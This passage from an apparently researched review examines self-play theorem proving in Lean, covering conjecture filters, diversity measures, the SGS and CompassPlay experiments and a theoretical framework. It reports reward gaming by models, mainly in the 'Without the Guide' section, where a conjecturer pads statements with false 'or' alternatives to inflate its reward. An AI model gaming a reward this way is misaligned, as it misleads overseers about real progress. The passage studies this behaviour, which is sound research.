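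The score does not detect `long`, however. Each additional part lengthens the statement but also requires another hint in the proof, so the ratio hardly changes between one part and fourteen. Redundant proof steps, though, raise the score. STP limits this effect by using the shortest accepted proof and giving longer proofs less weight in training.

The score can also penalize good statements. If length means the number of characters, the seed 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² scores only about 0.25, because its proof, `nlinarith [h0]`, is short. A short proof that depends on one clever hint is elegant by most standards, and many miniF2F problems have such proofs. The cut-off is also relative, so the filter removes a fifth of every batch, regardless of the batch's quality.

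Tests for equivalence with the seed are meant to catch conjectures that only restate it. In the Isabelle experiments, Dong and Ma rejected a conjecture if the tool `solve_direct` found it equivalent to the statement in its prompt. They describe no such test for the Lean run. Even a good test might accept the remainder conjecture, which is weaker than its seed and allows values of *x* that the seed excludes. It would also accept a copy of another theorem or of a conjecture from an earlier round.

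**A language model's rating** can reflect relevance and clarity, as it does with Bailey and colleagues' judge. Only this measure could plausibly identify a correct but pointless statement, but a rater can miss the contradiction in `vacuous` because each hypothesis looks normal on its own. A conjecturer trained on the ratings may also learn to write whatever the rater scores highly.

### Variety on the surface

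Each of these filters checks one conjecture at a time, so a conjecturer could pass all of them with a thousand versions of the same good idea. STP addresses this by reweighting towards the unproved statements, which balances topics, but conjectures on the same topic may still all need the same technique.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* argues that even the number of theorems a prover can prove is a poor measure of progress, because they could all be increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. It proposes counting the theorems *near* the ones the prover knows:

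$$K_\tau(f)=\{\,x' : \text{some } x \text{ has } \mathrm{succ}(x,f)\ge p \text{ and is at most } \tau \text{ links from } x'\,\}.$$

Here succ(*x*, *f*) is the chance that prover *f* proves *x* in one attempt, *p* is a fixed threshold, and links join neighbouring theorems. Suppose two provers each know six theorems. One prover's six are all in the same cluster and have mostly the same neighbours. The other's are spread over two clusters, so more theorems are within one link and its knowledge counts as more diverse. The framework assumes that a program can quickly list the neighbours of any theorem, so applying the measure to Lean would require writing that program. The framework also proposes training a model to estimate how similar a theorem's neighbours are to one another, so that the conjecturer can favour dissimilar ones, but this also requires the list of neighbours.

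A simple measure of variety can be misleading, as experiments outside formal proof show. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) examined R-Zero, a self-play system that generates mathematics questions in ordinary language. R-Zero has no proof checker and trains on the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. It penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch. This penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but two other measures showed increasing repetition. Questions became more similar to those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly required the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits might require the same calculation as one about cars and their wheels.

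To measure this, Li, He and colleagues had a model translate each question into a short program that solves it, and compared the programs. They penalized repetition in the programs within a round and across rounds. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero. The new system also mixes old questions into each round's training, which may account for some of the difference.

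The same problem could well arise in Lean. STP removes exact duplicates but does not penalize conjectures that resemble earlier ones. The pass-rate cut-off gives some protection, because conjectures that the prover proves reliably no longer qualify. But if the prover loses the ability to use a technique between its periodic retrainings, conjectures that need that technique would qualify again. Comparing accepted proofs would be the natural Lean version of comparing programs, although it would group together the many different inequalities that `nlinarith` proves.

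### Why easy statements can still help

The best argument for training on imperfect conjectures is that, without them, the prover often learns almost nothing. At the stalled Isabelle checkpoint that Dong and Ma examined, the prover found 131 correct proofs, which covered at most 131 of about 79,000 unproved statements, but it proved at least 47% of STP's conjectures. STP allows at most as many conjectures in a round as there are unproved statements. At that limit, the prover would prove at least 37,000 conjectures, more than 280 times the number of statements it proved.

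That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit. The 47% includes conjectures that are easy for the prover, and the prover doesn't train on those with a pass rate of 1/2 or more. Still, even a small fraction of 37,000 is far more than 131. A theorem also doesn't need to be beautiful for its proof to be useful. A proof of the remainder conjecture is an example of correct Lean code with the right theorem names, which a prover has to write for every problem. Onda and colleagues similarly keep the conjectures that `aesop` can prove as possible training problems, and exclude them only when judging how well the generator works.

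Too many easy proofs can be harmful, though. *Learning to Disprove* also trains its model on an easier companion to each problem, and Li and colleagues warn that the model could fall into a "low-difficulty trap" and write mostly short proofs. They recommend giving the easier proofs less weight.

A prover can have many accepted proofs and still not improve on other problems. LeanConjecturer's prover became much more reliable on its training conjectures but proved no more of its test conjectures, and GAR's prover did not improve on miniF2F when its conjecturer was untrained.

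Training on increasingly difficult self-generated tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will solve more problems either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) studied the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which invents and solves programming tasks. Its tasks became harder during training, and the trained model beat its base model when both had few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base model did slightly better, though not by a statistically significant margin. Training had apparently made the model more reliable without expanding the range of problems it could solve. Chae and colleagues also changed the reward to favour tasks that the model solves half the time, and the final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

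STP's lead over its base model on miniF2F grew slightly with more attempts, which does not fit that pattern. The difference may be due to the proof checker, the much longer training or the kind of task.

High-quality conjectures can be useless for a benchmark too. Onda and colleagues highlight the theorem that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open, which would fit well in a topology textbook. But miniF2F contains no topology, so a prover could master many such theorems without solving another miniF2F problem. Practice on a clumsy inequality with a loose bound might help more on that test. And a prover that already proves a theorem on every attempt gains very little from more practice on it, however good the theorem is.

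## Experiments that change the conjectures and watch the prover

Researchers can test the value of conjectures as practice by changing what the conjecturer writes, keeping the rest of the system the same, and counting what the prover goes on to prove. This is a better guide than reading the conjectures. Bailey and colleagues did this in the most detail, with Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). They found clear differences between kinds of conjecture, but they measured these differences on a fixed list of training problems and reported no score on miniF2F, ProofNet or PutnamBench.

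### The targets and the loop

The list contains 3,323 Lean statements, the targets. They come from Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of machine-translated problems that range from school to undergraduate level. Bailey and colleagues narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They removed every statement that the STP prover proved in more than half of eight attempts.
2. Kimina-Prover-Preview, a stronger model, made eight attempts at each remaining statement and eight at its negation. They removed a statement if the model proved the negation even once, or the statement itself more than twice.
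3. They drew 5,000 of the survivors at random.
4. GPT-5 mini looked for statements that were impossible to prove, and they removed the 1,677 that it labelled unsolvable.

The result is a list of hard problems, most of which probably have proofs. The list still contains false statements that both models missed, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. It may also contain vacuous statements, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to count a statement with contradictory hypotheses as solvable.

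The prover is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning in Lean. The conjecturer and the judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide, start as copies of the same model.

In each round, the prover makes eight attempts at every target. For each target it has never proved, the conjecturer writes one simpler lemma or related theorem, and the prover makes eight attempts at that too. The prover then trains on the accepted proofs of every target and conjecture with a pass rate of 1/2 or less. The Guide affects only the conjecturer's reward, so a low Guide rating doesn't exclude a conjecture's proofs from the prover's training.

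### What the Guide adds to the reward

The conjecturer's reward is the product of a solve-rate term and the Guide's score:

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

For a conjecture with pass rate *s*, the solve-rate term is

$$R_{\text{solve}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s \text{ is in the top 30\% of the batch,}\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Guide reads the target and the conjecture and gives three ratings. Relevance, *r*, runs from 0 to 5. The complexity of the conclusion, *c*, runs from 0 for a single clear claim to 4 for a long list of unrelated alternatives. Redundancy, *d*, is 1 if the conjecture has unnecessary hypotheses and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

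$$R_{\text{guide}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\ge 3,\\ r+(2-c)+(1-d) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The highest possible score is therefore 8. Here is how four conjectures would fare, assuming that none is among the easiest 30%:

| Conjecture | *r* | *c* | *d* | Guide score | Accepted proofs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful lemma | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 of 8 | 3.5 |
| Clean but unrelated theorem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 of 8 | 3.5 |
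| Copy of the target with new variable names | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 of 8 | 2.6 |
| Related statement with many alternatives | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 0 |

The score rules out conjectures with tangled conclusions but only penalizes irrelevant ones. An unrelated theorem that the prover rarely proves receives as much reward as a useful lemma that it proves half the time. In practice, the conjecturer starts out writing relevant statements because it is prompted to, and Bailey and colleagues report that the average Guide score started high and stayed high.

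### Counting solved targets and fitting a curve

Bailey and colleagues judge each run mainly by its cumulative solve rate on the 3,323 targets. This rate can never fall, and it can rise even if the prover learns nothing. Suppose the prover has a one in a thousand chance of proving a particular target on each attempt. In 200 rounds it makes 1,600 attempts, so it has an 80% chance of proving that target at least once. On a benchmark that allows 32 attempts, it would prove the same problem about 3% of the time.

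The cumulative rate alone can't show that a prover has improved. But Bailey and colleagues tracked how many targets the current prover could solve in eight attempts, and that number rose steadily. They also found that SGS did better than sampling more proofs from the untrained model.

To estimate where each run would end up if it continued for ever, they fitted a curve to its cumulative solve rate:

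$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here *C* is the number of model outputs so far, *R*₀ is the solve rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that the curve approaches. When *C* equals *C*ₘᵢ𝒹, the solve rate is halfway from *R*₀ to *A*. The exponent *B* determines how quickly it covers the rest. If *B* is 1, the solve rate has covered 90% of the distance when *C* is nine times *C*ₘᵢ𝒹. The fit excludes the first 100,000 outputs because unusually fast progress in the opening rounds distorts it.

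A fitted ceiling is a forecast, and some runs need more extrapolation than others. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve without the last 30% of the SGS run, the predicted ceiling fell by 1.6%. They sensibly treat the ceilings as a supplement to the measured solve rates.

### SGS against its baselines

The best of the three ways of training the prover without conjectures was a simple form of reinforcement learning that trains on correct proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most 1/2. SGS trains its prover the same way, so this run is a good control. Expert iteration was a close second.

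SGS stayed ahead of the control throughout, and its fitted ceiling is 7% higher, at 67.1%. The 7% is probably in percentage points, which would put the control's ceiling at about 60%. After 4 million outputs, the control had proved 59.5% of the targets, leaving 1,346 unproved. After 8 million, SGS had proved just under 10% of those 1,346. Even if it had also proved everything the control proved, its total would be at most about 63.5%. Its measured lead is therefore no more than four points, with twice as many outputs, and the rest of the seven-point gap is a prediction from the fit.

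Bailey and colleagues also ran STP on the same targets, using Dong and Ma's released code. STP was ahead at first, but SGS overtook it at about 1 million outputs, an eighth of the way through the SGS run. An experiment that stopped before then would have ranked STP higher.

The comparison with STP doesn't show which part of SGS made the difference, because the two systems differ in their seeds, their rewards and how they train the prover. Bailey and colleagues trained STP with the learning rate that had worked best for expert iteration alone and did not report a separate search for STP's best settings.

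After 6.3 million outputs, SGS had also proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved with four attempts at each. This is impressive for a model about a hundredth of the size, but its total counts every target proved at any point in a run that used about 1,900 outputs per target. The larger model would also prove more with more attempts.

### Removing one part at a time

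The most informative runs are the ones that change the conjectures. All of those in this table train the prover in the same way.

| Run | Conjecturer sees a target | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGS | yes | yes | yes | most (fitted ceiling 67.1%) |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | slightly fewer (65.5%) |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | fewer, but more than the control |
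| No target | no | yes | no | no more than the control |
| Control | no conjectures | – | – | about 60% (fitted ceiling) |

**Without a target**, the conjecturer gets the same prompt every time, a request for a theorem, neither trivial nor too hard, from a random area of mathematics. The conjecturer learned to write many statements that the prover could only just prove, but practice on them didn't help with the targets at all. This is strong evidence against the idea that any provable statement of the right difficulty is useful practice.

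This result is weaker evidence that conjectures have to be *relevant*, because removing the targets also removes a source of variety. A conjecturer prompted with over a thousand different targets has to write about many different things, while one given a single fixed prompt can drift towards a few kinds of theorem that earn reward. A run could separate the two effects by showing the conjecturer a varied set of statements unrelated to the targets. If the prover still gained nothing, relevance would be the better explanation.

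**Without the Guide**, the conjecturer collapsed into writing conclusions that join several claims with "or". By the end of the run, over 80% of its conjectures had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as the targets'. Bailey and colleagues give an example for a target about the sides of a triangle. Late in training, the full system produced a related theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural case to prove first. The version without the Guide produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

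The solve-rate term probably favours "or" because it makes a statement true and hard at the same time. Here is an invented example:

```
theorem alternatives (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) :
    x^2 + 1 < x ∨ x^3 + 2 < x ∨ x + 3 < 0 ∨ 2*x ≤ x^2 + 1
```

Only the last claim is ever true, and it is easy to prove because (*x* − 1)² is never negative. But the prover has to choose which claim to prove. If it chose at random, it would succeed in a quarter of its attempts, and the conjecturer's reward would be 0.75. With eight claims instead of four, the reward would be 0.875. The conjecturer can therefore raise its reward by adding false alternatives, and the prover mostly practices finding the true one.

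Without the Guide, the prover had far more solvable conjectures to train on than in the full system, yet it solved fewer targets. The 1.6-point gap between the fitted ceilings could easily be chance, since the fits alone vary by 1.1%. But even if the two runs had the same ceiling, the many extra proofs would have made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the view that conjectures help merely by supplying more Lean code.

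The run also doesn't show that the Guide can recognize a useful lemma, which is the central hypothesis behind SGS. Bailey and colleagues wrote the scoring rules after looking at bad conjectures from a long trial run. The rules give zero to conclusions with many unrelated alternatives, so such conclusions were likely to become rare. A short program that rejects long conclusions and repeated uses of "or" might have worked as well. A run with such a program would help show how much the relevance ratings contribute, but they don't report one.

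**With a frozen conjecturer**, one that never trains, the prover solved more targets than the control but fewer than with a trained conjecturer, even one without the Guide. The number of conjectures useful for training fell steadily during the run, as the prover mastered the kinds of statement the conjecturer could write. Once few were left, the system was doing little more than the control. AlphaProof's generator of variants is also frozen.

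Badly formatted outputs may also have put the frozen conjecturer at a disadvantage. At the start of training, the software could extract a statement from only 51.5% of the conjecturer's outputs. Bailey and colleagues accepted this because training would improve the formatting, but a frozen conjecturer isn't trained. Unless they fixed the formatting separately, about half of its outputs would have remained unusable. Some of the benefit of training the conjecturer may therefore come from learning to follow instructions rather than learning which theorems are worth trying.

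### The same conjecturer with a different prover

Changing how the prover learns can remove the benefit of conjectures. Bailey and colleagues also trained the prover with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts within a group. The fitted ceiling was then essentially the same with and without conjectures.

They trace this to a loss of variety in the prover's output. Under CISPO, the prover soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt, so it proved most statements in either all eight attempts or none. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost no signal to learn from. With the simpler method, the prover's answers remained varied, and the conjecturer learned to write statements with a range of pass rates.

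The gain from conjectures depends on the rest of the system. The same kind of conjecturer raised the fitted ceiling by about seven points with one training method and not at all with another. Even when a system with a conjecturer learns faster, the conjectures may not be the reason. *When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?*, a Stanford student report by Allen and Stäblein on arithmetic puzzles, describes a system that needed about a sixth of the usual training samples, although its conjecturer supplied usable problems on only 29% of steps. Repairing the conjecturer did not improve the result.

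Bailey and colleagues offer further evidence that their conjectures worked as stepping stones. For each of the last 300 targets that SGS proved, they divided the rounds before the proof into ten equal periods. The prover trained more often on conjectures written for a target as it got closer to proving that target. This is what we'd expect if the conjectures were leading up to the proof. But the prover and conjecturer were both improving throughout, so the prover might have been proving more conjectures about every target by then. The evidence would be more convincing if they had compared these conjectures with those for targets that SGS never proved, over the same rounds.

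### The hard targets and a second control

SGS proved about 130 of the 1,346 targets that the control never proved, but this comparison favours SGS because it includes only targets the control failed to prove.

The control made about 1,200 attempts at each target. SGS ran for about 200 rounds, so it made about 1,600, in addition to its attempts at conjectures. If either prover had a 1 in 2,000 chance of proving a target on each attempt, the control would miss that target 55% of the time. SGS would have a 55% chance of proving a target the control missed, even if its conjectures were worthless. About 240 such targets among the 1,346 would be enough to explain the whole result.

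Luck probably doesn't explain all of it. If it did, the control should still have been proving about one more target per round when it stopped, since 240 such targets were left. But its fitted ceiling is only about 20 targets above its final total, if the 7% means percentage points. SGS also made steady progress on the hard targets from early in its run, so the run's extra length can't be the only reason.

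But a forecast for the same control run may not hold for a new one. As a prover trains, its answers become less varied, and it may stop trying the approach that a particular target needs. A second run with a different random seed could keep different approaches and prove a different set of targets. The fair test is to run the control again from the start, for 8 million outputs, and count how many of the 1,346 targets it proves. SGS's 130 would be impressive if the new run proved 20, but if it proved 100, most of the apparent advantage would have come from the choice of targets and the longer run.

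Other researchers could run these experiments, since Bailey and colleagues have published their code and list of targets, and a single machine with eight H200 chips is enough. The code includes a separate script for each change to the conjecturer and for the two weaker controls. It lists no script for the strongest control, but running SGS with no conjectures should be equivalent.

### Changing only the reward

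*CompassPlay* describes further experiments on the same 3,323 targets, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. As in STP, the system gives the conjecturer a target that the prover has already proved. The experiments vary only the conjecturer's reward.

The main idea is to reward a conjecture if training on its proof would change the prover in the same direction as training on the proof of its seed. Let *g* be the gradient for the conjecture's proof, a list of the small changes to the prover's weights that would make that proof more likely. Let *g*ₛ be the same for the seed's proof. The reward is

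$$\cos(g,g_s)\times(1-J),$$

where the cosine is near 1 if the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and *J* is the overlap between the wording of the conjecture and its seed. The second factor is there because the easiest way to match the seed's gradient is to copy the seed.

The runs compare this reward, and each of its factors alone, with the plain reward 1 − *s*:

| Reward | Near-copies of the seed at round 115 | Average lead over 1 − *s*, rounds 15 to 115 |
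|---|---|---|
| Gradient match only | 71% | 3.1 more targets |
| Novelty only | 0% | 7.9 fewer targets |
| Both | 0% | 13.6 more targets |

These differences are tiny, at most 0.4% of the targets, and each reward had only one run. The run that mostly produced near-copies of theorems the prover had already proved still finished slightly ahead of the plain reward on average. Such copies may be about as useful as ordinary conjectures, but it seems more likely that differences of this size are noise.

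The headline result of *CompassPlay* looks much larger because, when progress is very slow, a lead of a few targets saves a lot of time. With the combined reward, the system needed 40% less GPU time to prove 2,010 targets, the total it reached with the plain reward in 150 rounds. The combined reward reached that total in round 93 and added only 21 more targets in the next 57 rounds.

SGS's ablations have larger differences, so they are better evidence that the content of conjectures matters. But they only cover a list of targets that the conjecturer was trying to help with, and a lemma that makes one target provable may not help prove anything else.

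### How far practice can reach

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* gives a way to think about problems that the conjecturer was not targeting. In its network of theorems, each link connects two theorems that are about equally hard for every prover of a given type, even if neither follows from the other.

In each round of this model's training loop, the conjecturer starts from a theorem that the prover can prove with probability at least *p* and picks one of its neighbours at random. The main result requires neighbours to differ by at most *p*/2, so the prover has at least a *p*/2 chance of proving the new theorem. If *p* is 50%, that chance is at least 25%, and a few attempts will usually produce a proof. The prover then trains on the new proofs, which raises its success rate on most of the new theorems to *p* again. This retraining keeps the guarantee from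 weakening with every link, so the prover can move outwards one link per round.

The main theorem says when this makes the number of provable theorems grow exponentially. The network has to be infinite and well connected, which means that any finite group of theorems has many links to theorems outside the group. For a conjecturer that picks neighbours with equal probability, there must be a constant κ such that, for every finite group *A*,

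$$\text{links leaving } A\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\times\text{total number of link-ends in } A.$$

A tree with three links at every theorem satisfies this condition. A connected group of *n* theorems in it has 3*n* link-ends and *n* + 2 links to the outside, so κ = 3 works. An endless chain doesn't satisfy the condition, because a stretch of *n* theorems has only two links to the outside for any *n*.

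If the condition holds, then with high probability the number of theorems that the prover can prove after *t* rounds is at least

$$K\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}.$$

The constant *K* depends mainly on the starting theorems, and ε is the share of each round's theorems that the prover may fail to learn. For the tree, if ε is close to 0, the guaranteed number grows by 12% per round and doubles about every six rounds. If ε is above 1/18, or 5.6%, there is no guarantee.

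This result is encouraging about how many theorems self-play can reach, but it does not guarantee that self-play will reach any particular one. The prover's knowledge can grow exponentially without reaching a given benchmark problem. In the tree, 3,070 theorems lie within ten links of a single seed, but a random walk from the seed has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of being at a given theorem ten links away after ten steps. At 20 links, the chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

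*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* includes an example in which each step between theorems is easy but the number of steps can be enormous. Each theorem states that some power of a fixed element *g* equals a given element *h*, and proving it means finding the exponent. Multiplying *h* by *g* gives a neighbouring theorem whose exponent is larger by one, so a prover that can solve either should be able to solve the other. The theorems form a cycle, which in the groups that cryptographers use is so long that no computer could step from a given seed to a typical theorem.

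Clusters cause a similar problem. Suppose each theorem has links to the 999 others in its cluster and to four theorems elsewhere. A conjecturer that picks neighbours at random leaves the cluster in 0.4% of its steps. If the seeds are all inequalities and the test problem is about finite groups, the system could generate inequalities for a very long time. The framework's improved conjecturer favours dissimilar neighbours, and in an idealized version of this example it leaves the cluster in about 80% of its steps.

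Nobody has measured these distances for real Lean statements, so the theory can't predict a benchmark score. The theory also leaves out much of what real conjecturers do. Its conjecturer doesn't adapt to the current prover, and it starts from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine two known theorems into a third. Still, the theory fits STP's larger gain on miniF2F than on ProofNet, since miniF2F is presumably closer to STP's seeds.

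It also suggests why showing the conjecturer a target was so important in SGS. A conjecturer given a target can avoid most of the branches that a random walk would explore. Developers can't give it a held-out problem as a target without spoiling the test. The prover can therefore reach a distant test problem only if some target happens to lie near it, or if the prover learns techniques general enough that the problem is closer to the seeds than it looked.
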